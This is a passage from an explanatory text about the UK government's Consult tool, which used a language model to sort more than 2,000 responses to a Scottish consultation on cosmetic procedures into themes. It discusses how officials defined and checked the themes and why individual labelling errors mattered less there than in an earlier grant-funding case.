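A more encouraging example comes from Scotland. When governments ask the public about a proposed policy, officials may have to read thousands of written answers and sort them by theme. The UK government built Consult, a tool that uses a language model to do this. Its first live use was on a Scottish Government consultation about cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers, which received more than 2,000 responses.

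According to the UK government's May 2025 announcement, the tool first proposed themes for each of six open questions. Scottish officials checked and refined these themes before the tool assigned responses to them. Because this was the first live use, officials also reviewed every response. They agreed with the tool most of the time, and the disagreements had almost no effect on which themes were most common.

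This process avoided two of the mistakes in the NEH case. People who knew the subject defined the categories before the model applied them, and someone compared the labels with human judgement. The result still doesn't prove that the labels were right. If reviewers could see the tool's choice before making their own, some of the agreement may come from overreliance on the tool. The comparison also covered only the labels, so it doesn't show whether explanations or confidence scores would have helped the reviewers.

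Individual errors also mattered less in this task. If the tool puts a comment about training under "safety" and makes another mistake in the opposite direction, the ranking of themes may stay the same and nobody loses anything. With the humanities grants, each wrong "Yes" could cost a particular person or museum their funding.
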